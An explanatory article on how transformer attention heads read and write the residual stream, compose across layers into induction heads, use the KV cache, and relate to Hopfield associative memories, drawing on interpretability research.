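# How attention in transformers stores and retrieves information across layers

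## What does an attention head read and write?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually a text, by repeatedly updating one vector for each element of the sequence. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and the design has since become standard for large language models. Its characteristic operation, attention, lets the vector for one word take in information from the vectors of other words. Each layer has several attention heads that do this. A head picks positions in the text, takes some information from each, and adds the result to the vector at the position the model is processing. Later layers can use what earlier layers added, so researchers often describe a transformer as having a working memory. The accuracy of that description depends on what a head takes in and where its output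 goes.

### From tokens to a prediction

The 2017 model had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. Most current language models are decoder-only, meaning they use just the decoder to predict the next token from all the tokens before it. A token is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Vaswani and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German together. A token's position is its place in the text.

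The computation starts with the embedding, a learned table with a vector of $d$ numbers for each token in the vocabulary. In the 2017 base model, $d$ was 512. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, six in that model's decoder and 96 in the later language model GPT-3. Each block consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Information moves between positions only in the attention layer. The MLP layer applies the same function to each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer one, typically of length $4d$, sets the negative numbers to zero or applies a similar nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to length $d$.

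After the last block, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that sum to 1. The software running the model then chooses a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Information in a decoder flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this with a mask that sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the attention softmax, giving those positions a weight of exactly zero. The model also needs some record of word order, because shuffling the inputs of an unmasked attention layer only shuffles its outputs in the same way, as Scardapane (2024) proves in *Alice's Adventures in a differentiable wonderland*. Some models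 add a vector that encodes position to each embedding. Others, including those with the popular rotary scheme, use position only when a head compares two positions, and don't add it to the vectors that pass from layer to layer.

### The residual stream

Neither kind of layer replaces the vector it receives. It computes an output and adds it on. The running vector at a position goes by the name of residual stream, a term that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised. After $L$ blocks, the residual stream at position $i$ is

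$$x_i^{L} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{h}\text{head}_i^{\,l,h} + \text{MLP}_i^{\,l}\Big),$$

where $x_i^0$ is the embedding, and the inner sum runs over the heads $h$ of layer $l$. Since the unembedding is a matrix, it distributes over this sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, accordingly write the logits as a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the embedding. This makes it possible to compute how much a particular head directly raised the logit of, say, "Paris", apart from anything it did by way of later layers.

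A component reads by multiplying the residual stream vector by a matrix, which keeps some directions of the vector and discards others. It writes by adding a vector to the stream. A single head works in a small space, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or thousands, so two heads can write in directions that do not overlap, without changing each other's contributions. What a component adds stays in the stream unless a later component adds the opposite, as some appear to do.

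The residual stream is crowded. Elhage and colleagues point out that one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers together have 100 times as many. The stream carries information in directions, and its individual coordinates have no particular meaning, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust every matrix to match without changing the model's behavior.

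The sum above leaves out the normalisation that current models apply to the vector before each read. This involves dividing the vector by a measure of its overall size. The divisor depends on the entire vector, so a large contribution from one head shrinks what later layers receive from all the others. Elhage and colleagues omit this step from their main equations, and Ferrando and colleagues note that it reduces to ordinary matrix arithmetic if one treats the divisor as a constant. For a single recorded run, the divisor is known and the contributions add up exactly. The same calculation may not predict the effect of removing a component, because that would also change the divisor.

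### One lookup by hand

From the residual stream at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors with three learned matrices:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j.$$

The query $q_i$ stands for what the head seeks at the current position $i$. The key $k_j$ serves as the address of position $j$, and the value $v_j$ is what the head can take from there. The head scores each pair by a scaled dot product, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

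$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}},$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. An attention weight is thus a share between 0 and 1, and the shares over all available positions sum to 1. The head averages the values with these weights, and an output matrix brings the result back to length $d$:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad \text{head}_i = W_O\, r_i.$$

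Vaswani and colleagues described the last step as joining the results of all heads in a layer end to end and multiplying by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and showed that multiplying each head's result by its own block, then adding the products, gives the same output. Heads in one layer therefore work independently.

An attention head might, at a pronoun, search for a name the pronoun could refer to. This example uses the three-token text "Mary said she" and invented numbers, with $d_k = 4$ and the query $(2, 2, 0, 0)$ at "she".

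| Token | Key | Dot product with query | Score (divided by $\sqrt{4}$) | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 8 | 4 | 54.60 | 0.94 | (10, 0) |
| said | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.05 | (0, 10) |
| she | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 | (10, 10) |

The exponentials sum to 58.32, and dividing each by that total gives the weights (which appear to sum to 1.01 because of rounding). The weighted sum of the values is about $(9.5, 0.6)$. If the residual stream had six dimensions, and the output matrix sent the first entry to dimension 2 and the second to dimension 5, the head would add $(0, 9.5, 0, 0, 0.6, 0)$ to the stream at "she". This lookup doesn't change the streams at "Mary" and "said".

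Scardapane compares the operation with a dictionary in a programming language, which returns an entry when the key matches exactly and an error otherwise. A head that always took the best match would have returned only the value at "Mary", $(10, 0)$. The softmax mixes in a little of every value so that the head can be trained. A hard choice of the best match has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so training by gradients could not improve it.

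Adding 100 to all three scores changes none of the weights, because the weights depend only on differences between scores. The weights still sum to 1 when no key fits, so a head cannot attend to nothing. If the value at "Mary" were $(0, 0)$, that position would add nothing to the head's output despite its weight of 0.94. This is one reason researchers dispute what attention weights explain.

Without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the scores would be 8, 2 and 0, and "Mary" would get a weight of 0.997. Vaswani and colleagues reasoned that if the entries of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With the 64-dimensional keys of the 2017 model, typical dot products would have a magnitude of about 8, large enough to push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish. They suspected this was why unscaled attention did worse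 with long keys.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

Queries, keys and values are intermediate results, and one can substitute them away:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j,$$

with $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. Elhage and colleagues call the part of the head that $W_{QK}$ describes the QK circuit and the part that $W_{OV}$ describes the OV circuit. (Ferrando and colleagues write vectors as rows, so the same products appear there in reverse order.) No one would run a model this way, since both products are large $d \times d$ matrices that contain only as much information as the small ones. As a description, though, the rewriting is exact, and it divides the head in two. The QK circuit decides where the head attends. The OV circuit decides what the head copies from the attended position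 and how it writes it.

The "Mary said she" example shows this division. Changing $W_V$ so that the value at "Mary" becomes $(0, 10)$ leaves the weights at 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, but the head writes a quite different vector. If we instead swap the keys of "Mary" and "said" and keep the values the same, the head writes about $(0.6, 9.5)$, which is mostly the value at "said".

Elhage and colleagues justify treating the circuits separately with a thought experiment. They imagine running a model once to record every attention weight, which depends only on the QK side, and then running it again with those weights fixed. In an attention-only model without normalisation, the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens. MLP layers break this linearity, so in a full transformer, fixing the weights simplifies only the attention layers.

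Elhage and colleagues also trained such attention-only models. In a model with a single layer, multiplying a head's QK and OV matrices out through the embedding and unembedding turns each into a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table holds the score between each current token and each earlier token. The OV table holds the amount by which an earlier token, once attended to, raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has some 2.5 billion entries, so the researchers looked at the largest. Many of these corresponded to copying. For instance, the tokenizer keeps "Ralph" whole after a space but splits it into "R" and "alph" without one. At "R", some heads attend back to an earlier whole "Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". By a summary statistic based on the eigenvalues of the OV table, 10 of 12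 heads in one model were mainly copying heads. The researchers acknowledge that the statistic is imperfect, because a matrix can pass it and still lower some tokens' own logits.

The mistakes this division causes are better evidence that it is more than notation. Suppose one head supports both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit makes "keep" raise the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit receives no information about which word attended to "keep", so the head must also support "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the tables of their one-layer models.

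The separation holds only within one head, for a given input. Both circuits read from the same residual stream, which, from the second layer on, also contains what earlier heads wrote. An earlier head can therefore change where a later head attends, what it copies, or both. Researchers call this composition.

### Three stores that share the name "memory"

The residual stream at one position is a memory in the sense that later layers can read what earlier layers wrote. Every layer adds to it, and the model uses the stream after the last layer to make a prediction. The next token begins with a fresh stream.

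The KV cache, which stores the keys and values of all earlier positions at every layer, is what carries over from one token to the next. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) derives from the head formula that the output at the newest position depends on only that position's query, but on the keys and values of every position so far. Because the mask prevents later tokens from changing the keys and values of earlier ones, the software computes them once and keeps them. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) models the cache as the memory state of the whole process, with an update that only appends new vectors at each layer. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calls it "write-once per token and read-forever". Vaswani and colleagues had already used the term "memory keys and values" for what the decoder took from the encoder.

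A recurrent network, an older design, carries a fixed-size state from token to token and has to overwrite it as it goes. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) argue in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* that a decoder-only transformer is also a recurrent network, but one whose state can grow without bound. When they bounded the state with a rule that drops cache entries according to the attention each receives, performance stayed close to the full model's on four long-text tasks, in some cases with an eighth of the original cache. Systems that evict entries no longer have an add-only memory. Singh stresses that eviction is irreversible and that performance drops abruptly on tasks whose answer may lie anywhere in the text.

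The parameters are the numbers learned in training. When the model runs, they are the same for every token of every text. People call them a memory because they hold facts that the current text does not mention. Ferrando and colleagues describe a proposal to view each MLP layer as a key-value memory, with the columns of its first matrix as keys and the rows of its second as values. These keys and values are parameters and are easy to confuse with those in the KV cache, which are vectors that the model computes afresh from each text.

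Singh's figures for Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, give a sense of scale. They are based on two bytes per number. Singh lists 64 heads of 128 dimensions each, which implies a residual stream of 8,192 dimensions.

| Store | How it changes | Size in Llama-3-70B | What "memory" refers to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at one position | Each layer adds to it | About 16 KB | One layer passing results to another; erasure and "memory management"; looking up what an earlier layer wrote |
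| KV cache | Each token appends keys and values at every layer | 0.33 MB per token, 42 GB for 128,000 tokens | Working memory for the text; lookup by content; retrieval from a long context |
| Parameters | Fixed after training | 140 GB | Facts learned in training; MLP layers as key-value memories |

Some mechanisms use both the residual stream and the cache. An earlier head writes into the residual stream at a past position, which helps build that position's key. A later head then attends using that key, which it reads from the cache. "Associative memory", a store searched by similarity of content, can refer to the keys and values of the current text or to associations fixed in the parameters, depending on the theory.

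### Tools for testing what a component does

To find out what a vector contains, researchers usually look for features, which are directions in the model's vectors that stand for recognisable properties, such as a text being in French. They commonly find features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a vector $h$ as $\hat{h} = b + Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the candidate directions and nearly all entries of $z$ are zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active directions, but this does not guarantee that the original model uses those directions. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) emphasise this limitation in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies.

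Ablation means switching a component off to see what changes. The experimenter replaces its output with zero, its average over many texts, or its output on another text. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists these among the standard variants. A drop in performance is evidence that the component mattered for that input. The component may still have mattered if performance doesn't drop, because another pathway may do the same job.

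Activation patching, a more specific method, overwrites some of a model's internal vectors with ones recorded on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model predicts "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "Rome" after "The Colosseum is in". We record the vectors from the Eiffel Tower prompt, then rerun the Colosseum prompt with the vector at one layer and position replaced by the recorded one. If the prediction moves towards "Paris", the recorded vector carried information that separates the two cases. If nothing changes, that information lay elsewhere.

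The same kind of replacement can target half of a head. Elhage and colleagues recorded attention weights and reused them in later runs while changing what the heads wrote. Because the attention weights were fixed, any effect had to come through the OV circuits.

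## How do heads in different layers work together?

What a head writes to the residual stream normally stays there, so a head in layer 40 can use what a head in layer 3 wrote even if no layer in between does anything with it. Two heads can therefore carry out an operation together that neither could alone. The best-studied case is induction, in which heads in different layers continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

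### Direct connections between distant layers

Suppose an early component computes an internal result $a$ and adds $W_O^1 a$ to the stream. A later component begins by multiplying the stream by its own input matrix, $W_I^2$. If $x_{\text{rest}}$ stands for everything else in the stream, the later component receives

$$W_I^2\, x = W_I^2 W_O^1\, a + W_I^2\, x_{\text{rest}}.$$

Elhage and colleagues call the product $W_I^2 W_O^1$ the virtual weights between the two components. The software never computes this matrix, but the earlier component's result reaches the later one as if this matrix connected them, apart from rescaling by the normalisation step, however many layers lie in between. An attention head has three input matrices ($W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$), so any earlier component has three sets of virtual weights to it.

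In the "Mary said she" example, a head added $(0, 9.5, 0, 0, 0.6, 0)$ to the stream at "she". If a later head's query matrix picks out dimensions 2 and 5, this addition contributes $(9.5, 0.6)$ to the later query. If the matrix picks out dimensions 1 and 3 instead, the virtual weights are all zero, so nothing the first head writes affects the later query.

Heads that use separate subspaces, meaning limited sets of directions, don't interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with wide residual streams, the embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of the dimensions. The remaining dimensions can carry information between layers.

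The residual stream has limited space. Halfway through a deep model, the MLP layers on either side together have far more neurons than the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues conclude that the layers must communicate in superposition, storing more features than there are dimensions by using directions that aren't quite perpendicular. Two directions 80 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.17, so a component that reads one also picks up 17% of whatever lies along the other. Some components may free up space that earlier ones used. Superposition also makes virtual weights harder to interpret, since two unrelated components will usually overlap a little by chance.

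### Composition through the query, the key and the value

A later head can use an earlier head's output in three ways. In Q-composition, the output becomes part of the later head's query, which affects what the head matches against. In K-composition, it becomes part of the key at an earlier position, which affects how well that position matches the query. In V-composition, it becomes part of the value, which affects what the later head copies.

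All three follow from the head formula. Take an attention-only model without normalisation, and consider one head in the first layer and one in the second. If $x_j$ is the embedding at position $j$, the first head adds

$$u_j = \sum_{m \le j} a^{1}_{jm}\, W_{OV}^{1}\, x_m,$$

so the second head reads $x_j + u_j$. Its score for positions $i$ and $j$, before the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, is

$$(x_i + u_i)^{\top} W_{QK}^{2}\, (x_j + u_j) = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}^{2} x_j + u_i^{\top} W_{QK}^{2} x_j + x_i^{\top} W_{QK}^{2} u_j + u_i^{\top} W_{QK}^{2} u_j.$$

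The first term compares two tokens, which is all a one-layer model can do. The second is Q-composition and the third is K-composition. The last term combines the two by comparing something an earlier head brought to position $i$ with something it brought to position $j$.

V-composition doesn't affect the score. It adds this to the second head's output:

$$\sum_{j \le i} a^{2}_{ij}\, W_{OV}^{2}\, u_j = \sum_{m \le i} \Big(\sum_{j=m}^{i} a^{2}_{ij}\, a^{1}_{jm}\Big)\, W_{OV}^{2} W_{OV}^{1}\, x_m.$$

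The right-hand side has the form of a single head, with its own attention weights (in the large brackets) and its own OV matrix. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. For instance, if both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head moves information from two tokens back. The 5,120 heads of Llama-3-70B form about 12.9 million such pairs, each with one head in a later layer than the other.

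Most of these pairs may do nothing useful. Elhage and colleagues tested the virtual heads of a two-layer model by fixing all the attention weights, which held Q- and K-composition constant. They found that the contributions that had passed through two heads reduced the model's prediction error only slightly. They speculated that virtual heads matter more in larger models, where they could carry pieces of information too small to need a whole head, such as the tense of a passage.

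### What a head cannot reach

Composition has to run from earlier layers to later ones. A head in layer $n$ computes the key and value for position $j$ from the stream as it enters that layer:

$$k_j = W_K\, x_j^{\,n-1}, \qquad v_j = W_V\, x_j^{\,n-1}, \qquad x_j^{\,n-1} = x_j^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{n-1}\big(\text{output of layer } l \text{ at } j\big).$$

The sum stops at layer $n-1$, so the head has no access to anything that layer $n$ or a deeper layer computed at position $j$, however far back $j$ is in the text.

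A head can read only what earlier positions had computed before the head's own layer, even though the model has already run those positions through all of its layers by the time it generates a new token. Suppose layer 30 works out, at the word "it", which object "it" refers to. At the next token, heads in layers 31 and above can attend to "it" and read the answer, but heads in layers 1 to 30 cannot. The KV cache does not remove this limit, because it holds a separate set of keys and values for each layer, and those for layer 10, for example, are computed from the residual stream entering layer 10.

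Two heads in the same layer therefore cannot compose. Each head in a chain must be in a later layer than the one before it, so a model with 80 layers can chain at most 80 heads in a single pass. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point out that the model can get around this limit by writing an intermediate result into its text. The new token enters at the first layer, so heads in every layer can use it. But a token carries very little information. A choice from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens conveys at most about 16 bits, while the numbers in the residual stream at one position of Llama-3-70B take up about 131,000 bits.

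### Induction, step by step

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally".

One head alone would struggle with this. At the second "Aunt", it could easily match the first "Aunt", but attending there would give it information about "Aunt", and the word it needs is one position further on. In a first-layer head, the key at "Sally" depends only on the word "Sally" and its position, so nothing in it shows that "Aunt" came before. K-composition supplies the missing information:

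1. At "Sally", a head in an early layer attends to the token before it. It copies "Aunt" into the stream at "Sally", in a subspace that means "the last token was Aunt".
2. A head in a later layer computes its keys. Because the stream at "Sally" now contains the early head's output, so does the key.
3. At the second "Aunt", the later head computes a query from the current token. Its QK circuit gives a high score when the query's "the current token is Aunt" meets a key's "the last token was Aunt".
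4. "Sally" gets most of the attention weight. The OV circuit copies the identity of that token and raises the logit of "Sally".

The table shows the match at a few positions.

| Position | Token | What the early head adds there | Match with the query at the second "Aunt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First "Aunt" | Aunt | The last token was "visiting" | No |
| "Sally" | Sally | The last token was "Aunt" | Yes |
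| "sad" | sad | The last token was "feeling" | No |
| Second "Aunt" | Aunt | The last token was a comma | No |

The later head compares the current token, "Aunt", with the *previous* token at each position, so it attends to the token right after the first "Aunt" rather than to the first "Aunt" itself.

Elhage and colleagues described this mechanism in 2021 in attention-only models with two layers. Their one-layer models could also copy, but only by using learned statistics about which earlier words might plausibly come next. An induction head uses what followed the word earlier in the same text. To separate the two explanations, the researchers gave the two-layer model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. Learned statistics don't help predict random tokens, but the heads still attended to the token after each earlier occurrence. When there was no match, they attended to the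 first token and wrote very little.

The learned matrices also fit the account. If the mechanism works as described, the later head's QK circuit should match each token with itself through the early head, and its OV circuit should copy. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on both, using the eigenvalue statistic that the researchers used to detect copying. The researchers had found these heads by looking for strong K-composition, which doesn't guarantee that a head matches identical tokens.

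"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" measured K-composition by dividing the overall size of $W_{QK}^2 W_{OV}^1$ by the sizes of the two separate matrices, then subtracting the value expected from random matrices. The paper initially reported that the model had only one significant kind of composition, K-composition with a single previous-token head, but the software behind that measurement had a bug. The corrected figures still show that the previous-token head is important, but they also show some other composition. Two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The four steps are thus the minimal version of induction, and even a two-layer model used something more complicated.

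These models had no MLP layers, so studying them could not show whether induction matters in practice. Elhage and colleagues said that large models also form many induction heads, using the same K-composition, but left the evidence to a second paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* by Olsson and colleagues (2022). That paper examined how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to make better predictions by using the text it has already read.

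### Induction in a production model

Kamath and colleagues studied the same question in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's earlier method for tracing computations treated the attention weights as fixed. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, researchers could use it to trace the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but not to explain why the heads attended there. The new method splits a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the current position and one at the attended position.

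The heads that copied "Sally" relied mainly on two kinds of match, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. This is broader than the textbook mechanism, which matches one specific word. It still needs K-composition, because the name "Sally" alone doesn't indicate an aunt. Kamath and colleagues traced that information to heads that attend from "Sally" back to "Aunt" and write features for "the last token was Aunt". The scores of these heads came mostly from matching a first name with a title before a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", so they were not purely positional either. The researchers set aside the role of position, which presumably matters when a text mentions several people with titles.

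The researchers then tested the match on aunts and uncles by reducing that feature at "Sally", but only where it entered the QK circuits of the heads involved. The values were unchanged, so the heads could still copy "Sally", but the model stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the feature guides attention on this prompt. The effect required intervening on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the attention weights of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many, which suggests that some heads normally compensate when others stop attending.

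In a variant of the prompt, "Aunt Mary Sue" is followed later by "Aunt Mary", and the model predicts "Sue". The head's attention score for "Sue" combines at least two independent matches. A feature for "Mary" at the current position matches a feature for "the token after Mary" at "Sue", as in standard induction. Features for "name of an aunt or uncle" at the two positions also match each other. Cross-combinations, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contribute little. Because the head adds the matches together, a position with both gets a higher score than a position with only one.

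*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which describes an interactive tool for studying attention heads, reports that induction can be looser still. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, induction heads in early layers often match and copy exact tokens, while those in middle layers tend to match on something more abstract. Some heads match words across languages, pair opposites, or link the first item of one list to the first item of another.

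One of these heads responds to rhyme. In a poem where one line ends in "dream" and a later one in "gleam", the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The strongest pair of features was an "-ea" sound at the end of a line (at the current position) and a line break after an "ee" sound (at the attended position). From the attended position, the head reads "the current token is a line break" and writes "say a line break", so it predicts that the line ends after "gleam". The OV circuit works as it does in ordinary induction, but the QK circuit is more abstract because it matches a rhyme instead of an earlier "gleam".

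In another example from Luger and colleagues, composition hid the reason a head attended to a word. The text was about a trip to Zambia. When the model was processing "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", one head gave a weight of 0.87 to the unrelated word "a" in a remark about having "a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian organisation, and had written features for Zambia into the stream at "a". The later head tends to attend between places that do not belong together, and it was matching Ivory Coast with Zambia. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, which confirms that the match depends on the country. The evidence that the Zambia features came from the earlier head is less direct, because it is based on what that head's OV circuit writes, not on switching the head off.

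### Representations that many components read

In induction, a few heads write information that a few others read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations that many parts of the model read. They borrowed the idea from global workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They take no position on whether language models have experiences.

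Their starting point was what the model is in a position to say. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change to the stream at position $t$ would change the final stream at that position and later ones, and averaged the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying the unembedding by this matrix of derivatives, a Jacobian, gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Adding a little of the "spider" direction to the residual stream makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" now or later. This method is called the Jacobian lens. The J-space is the set of vectors that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

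Most of their measurements come from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The J-space had meaningful content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, and within that range it never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the stream. Later components responded to it disproportionately. Given a single J-space direction as input, the next MLP layer produced an output up to about ten times as large as it did for a random direction. Directions that individual neurons write to were not amplified this way. Part of the difference may arise because the lens picks directions with a large average effect on the final layer, and amplification along the way can produce such an effect.

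Some attention heads also appear to specialise in carrying J-space content from one position to another. Gurnee and colleagues selected the 1% of heads in the relevant layers whose OV circuits copied J-space directions most strongly and faithfully. They switched those heads off and compared the effect with that of switching off the same number of random heads from the same layers.

| Measure | Specialised heads off | Random heads off |
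|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 J-space tokens that stayed in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the predicted next token changed | 5% | 2% |

The specialised heads affected the J-space markedly and ordinary prediction modestly. They mattered far more in a test where the researchers inserted a concept into the stream during the user's message and asked the model whether it noticed one. Removing the specialised heads lowered the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while removing the random heads did not lower it.

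Gurnee and colleagues took prompts about the capital, language and continent of France and swapped the "France" direction for the "China" direction in the middle layers. The model then answered correctly for China in every case, which is the most direct evidence that the mechanisms behind all three answers read the same representation. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries but in none of the 48 for numbers. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or the lens finds the wrong directions for them, as it can only represent single-token concepts.

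Other mechanisms bypass the J-space. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When they asked for an author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model named a French author. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The language information that guides ordinary writing must therefore also exist elsewhere in the stream. The J-space looks like a small part of the model's main channel of communication that many different components can use.

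The lens also shows how sequential steps use up layers. On the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 gave the right answer, 49, without writing out any working. At the final position, 21 became the top-ranked token about 71% of the way through the model, 42 followed about 8% later, and 49 ranked first only in the last layers. Activation patching confirmed that these were the depths at which each number affected the answer. Very few heads at later positions can use a result that arrives this late. Writing out the steps avoids this problem, which may be why removing Claude Sonnet 4.5's J-space hurt its performance on school mathematics problems much less when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly.

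The J-space holds little at any one position. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space at each comma held only about six of the words so far across all the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When a list changed from animals to colours, the animals largely disappeared after a single colour. But each position has its own residual stream, so the model still had what it had stored at the earlier words. Heads in deep enough layers could still attend to those words from later positions.

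## Is attention a memory that is looked up by content?

An induction head finds "Sally" by the content of its key, wherever the name appears in the text, rather than by a numbered address. An associative memory also retrieves items by content, and its cue can be a damaged or partial copy of the item. Researchers built mathematical models of such memories decades before the transformer, and a recent model based on one of them performs almost the same computation as an attention head.

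### The Hopfield network

John Hopfield described the model in 1982 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, largely for this work. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) points out that associative memories and recurrent networks both existed before Hopfield, and that he showed recall could work like a physical system settling into a state of low energy.

The network has $N$ units, each in state $+1$ or $-1$, and a memory is one pattern of such states. To store $p$ patterns $\xi^1, \dots, \xi^p$, we set the coupling between each pair of different units to

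$$J_{ij} = \frac{\xi_i^1 \xi_j^1 + \xi_i^2 \xi_j^2 + \dots + \xi_i^p \xi_j^p}{N}.$$

No unit has a coupling to itself. The coupling between two different units is positive if they agree in most patterns and negative if they usually disagree. Recall starts from a damaged pattern $s$. Each step computes one unit's input, $h_i = \sum_j J_{ij}s_j$, and sets the unit to the sign of that input. For example, if four units store the single pattern $(+1, +1, -1, -1)$ and recall starts from $(+1, -1, -1, -1)$, the second unit receives an input of $0.75$ and flips to $+1$, which completes the pattern.

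To see why this process always stops, define the energy $E = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \ne j} J_{ij}s_is_j$. When unit $i$ flips, the energy changes by $2s_ih_i$, where $s_i$ is its old state. A unit flips only if its state disagrees with the sign of its input, so this change is negative. The network has finitely many states, so the energy can't keep falling forever. The network may still stop at the wrong memory, or at a state that isn't a memory. Dehghani gives the example of a state formed by majority vote among three random patterns. It resembles each of them halfway and has a higher energy than any of them, but the network can get stuck there.

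Every coupling mixes contributions from all the patterns, so the patterns interfere during recall. Dehghani calls this interference crosstalk and shows that its variance at each unit is about $p/N$. In one of his simulations, a network of 400 units holding 18 patterns recovered a pattern after he flipped 28% of its units. Recall breaks down at about $0.138N$ random patterns, or 55 for that network. This limit, which comes from work by Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky after Hopfield's 1982 paper, allows a few wrong units. For perfect recall, the capacity is proportional to $N/\log N$, as Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020) note in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*.

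### From an energy to an attention step

The classical energy adds up the squared overlap between the current state and each stored pattern. Later researchers replaced the square with a steeper function to reduce crosstalk. If the right pattern has an overlap of 1 and a wrong one 0.6, the squares are 1 and 0.36, but the tenth powers are 1 and 0.006. Capacity grows as $N^{n-1}$ with an $n$-th power and reaches $2^{N/2}$ with an exponential.

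Those networks still had binary states. Ramsauer and colleagues extended the exponential version to continuous vectors, which a neural network can train through. In the notation of this report, let the stored patterns be keys $k_1, \dots, k_N$ of dimension $d$, and let the state be a query $q$. Leaving out a constant, their energy is

$$E(q) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\beta k_j \cdot q} + \frac{1}{2}\, q \cdot q.$$

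The first term is low when $q$ matches at least one key well, and the second stops $q$ from growing without limit. The number $\beta$ sets how much the best match outweighs the others in the energy.

To lower this energy, Ramsauer and colleagues replace the first term with its tangent at the current $q$. The slope of that tangent is $-\sum_j p_j k_j$, where $p_j$ is the softmax of the scores $\beta k_j \cdot q$. Minimising the tangent plus $\frac{1}{2}q \cdot q$ gives

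$$q^{\text{new}} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j k_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{\beta k_j \cdot q}}{\sum_m e^{\beta k_m \cdot q}}.$$

The first term curves downwards, so its tangent never lies below it. A step that lowers the approximation therefore never raises the true energy.

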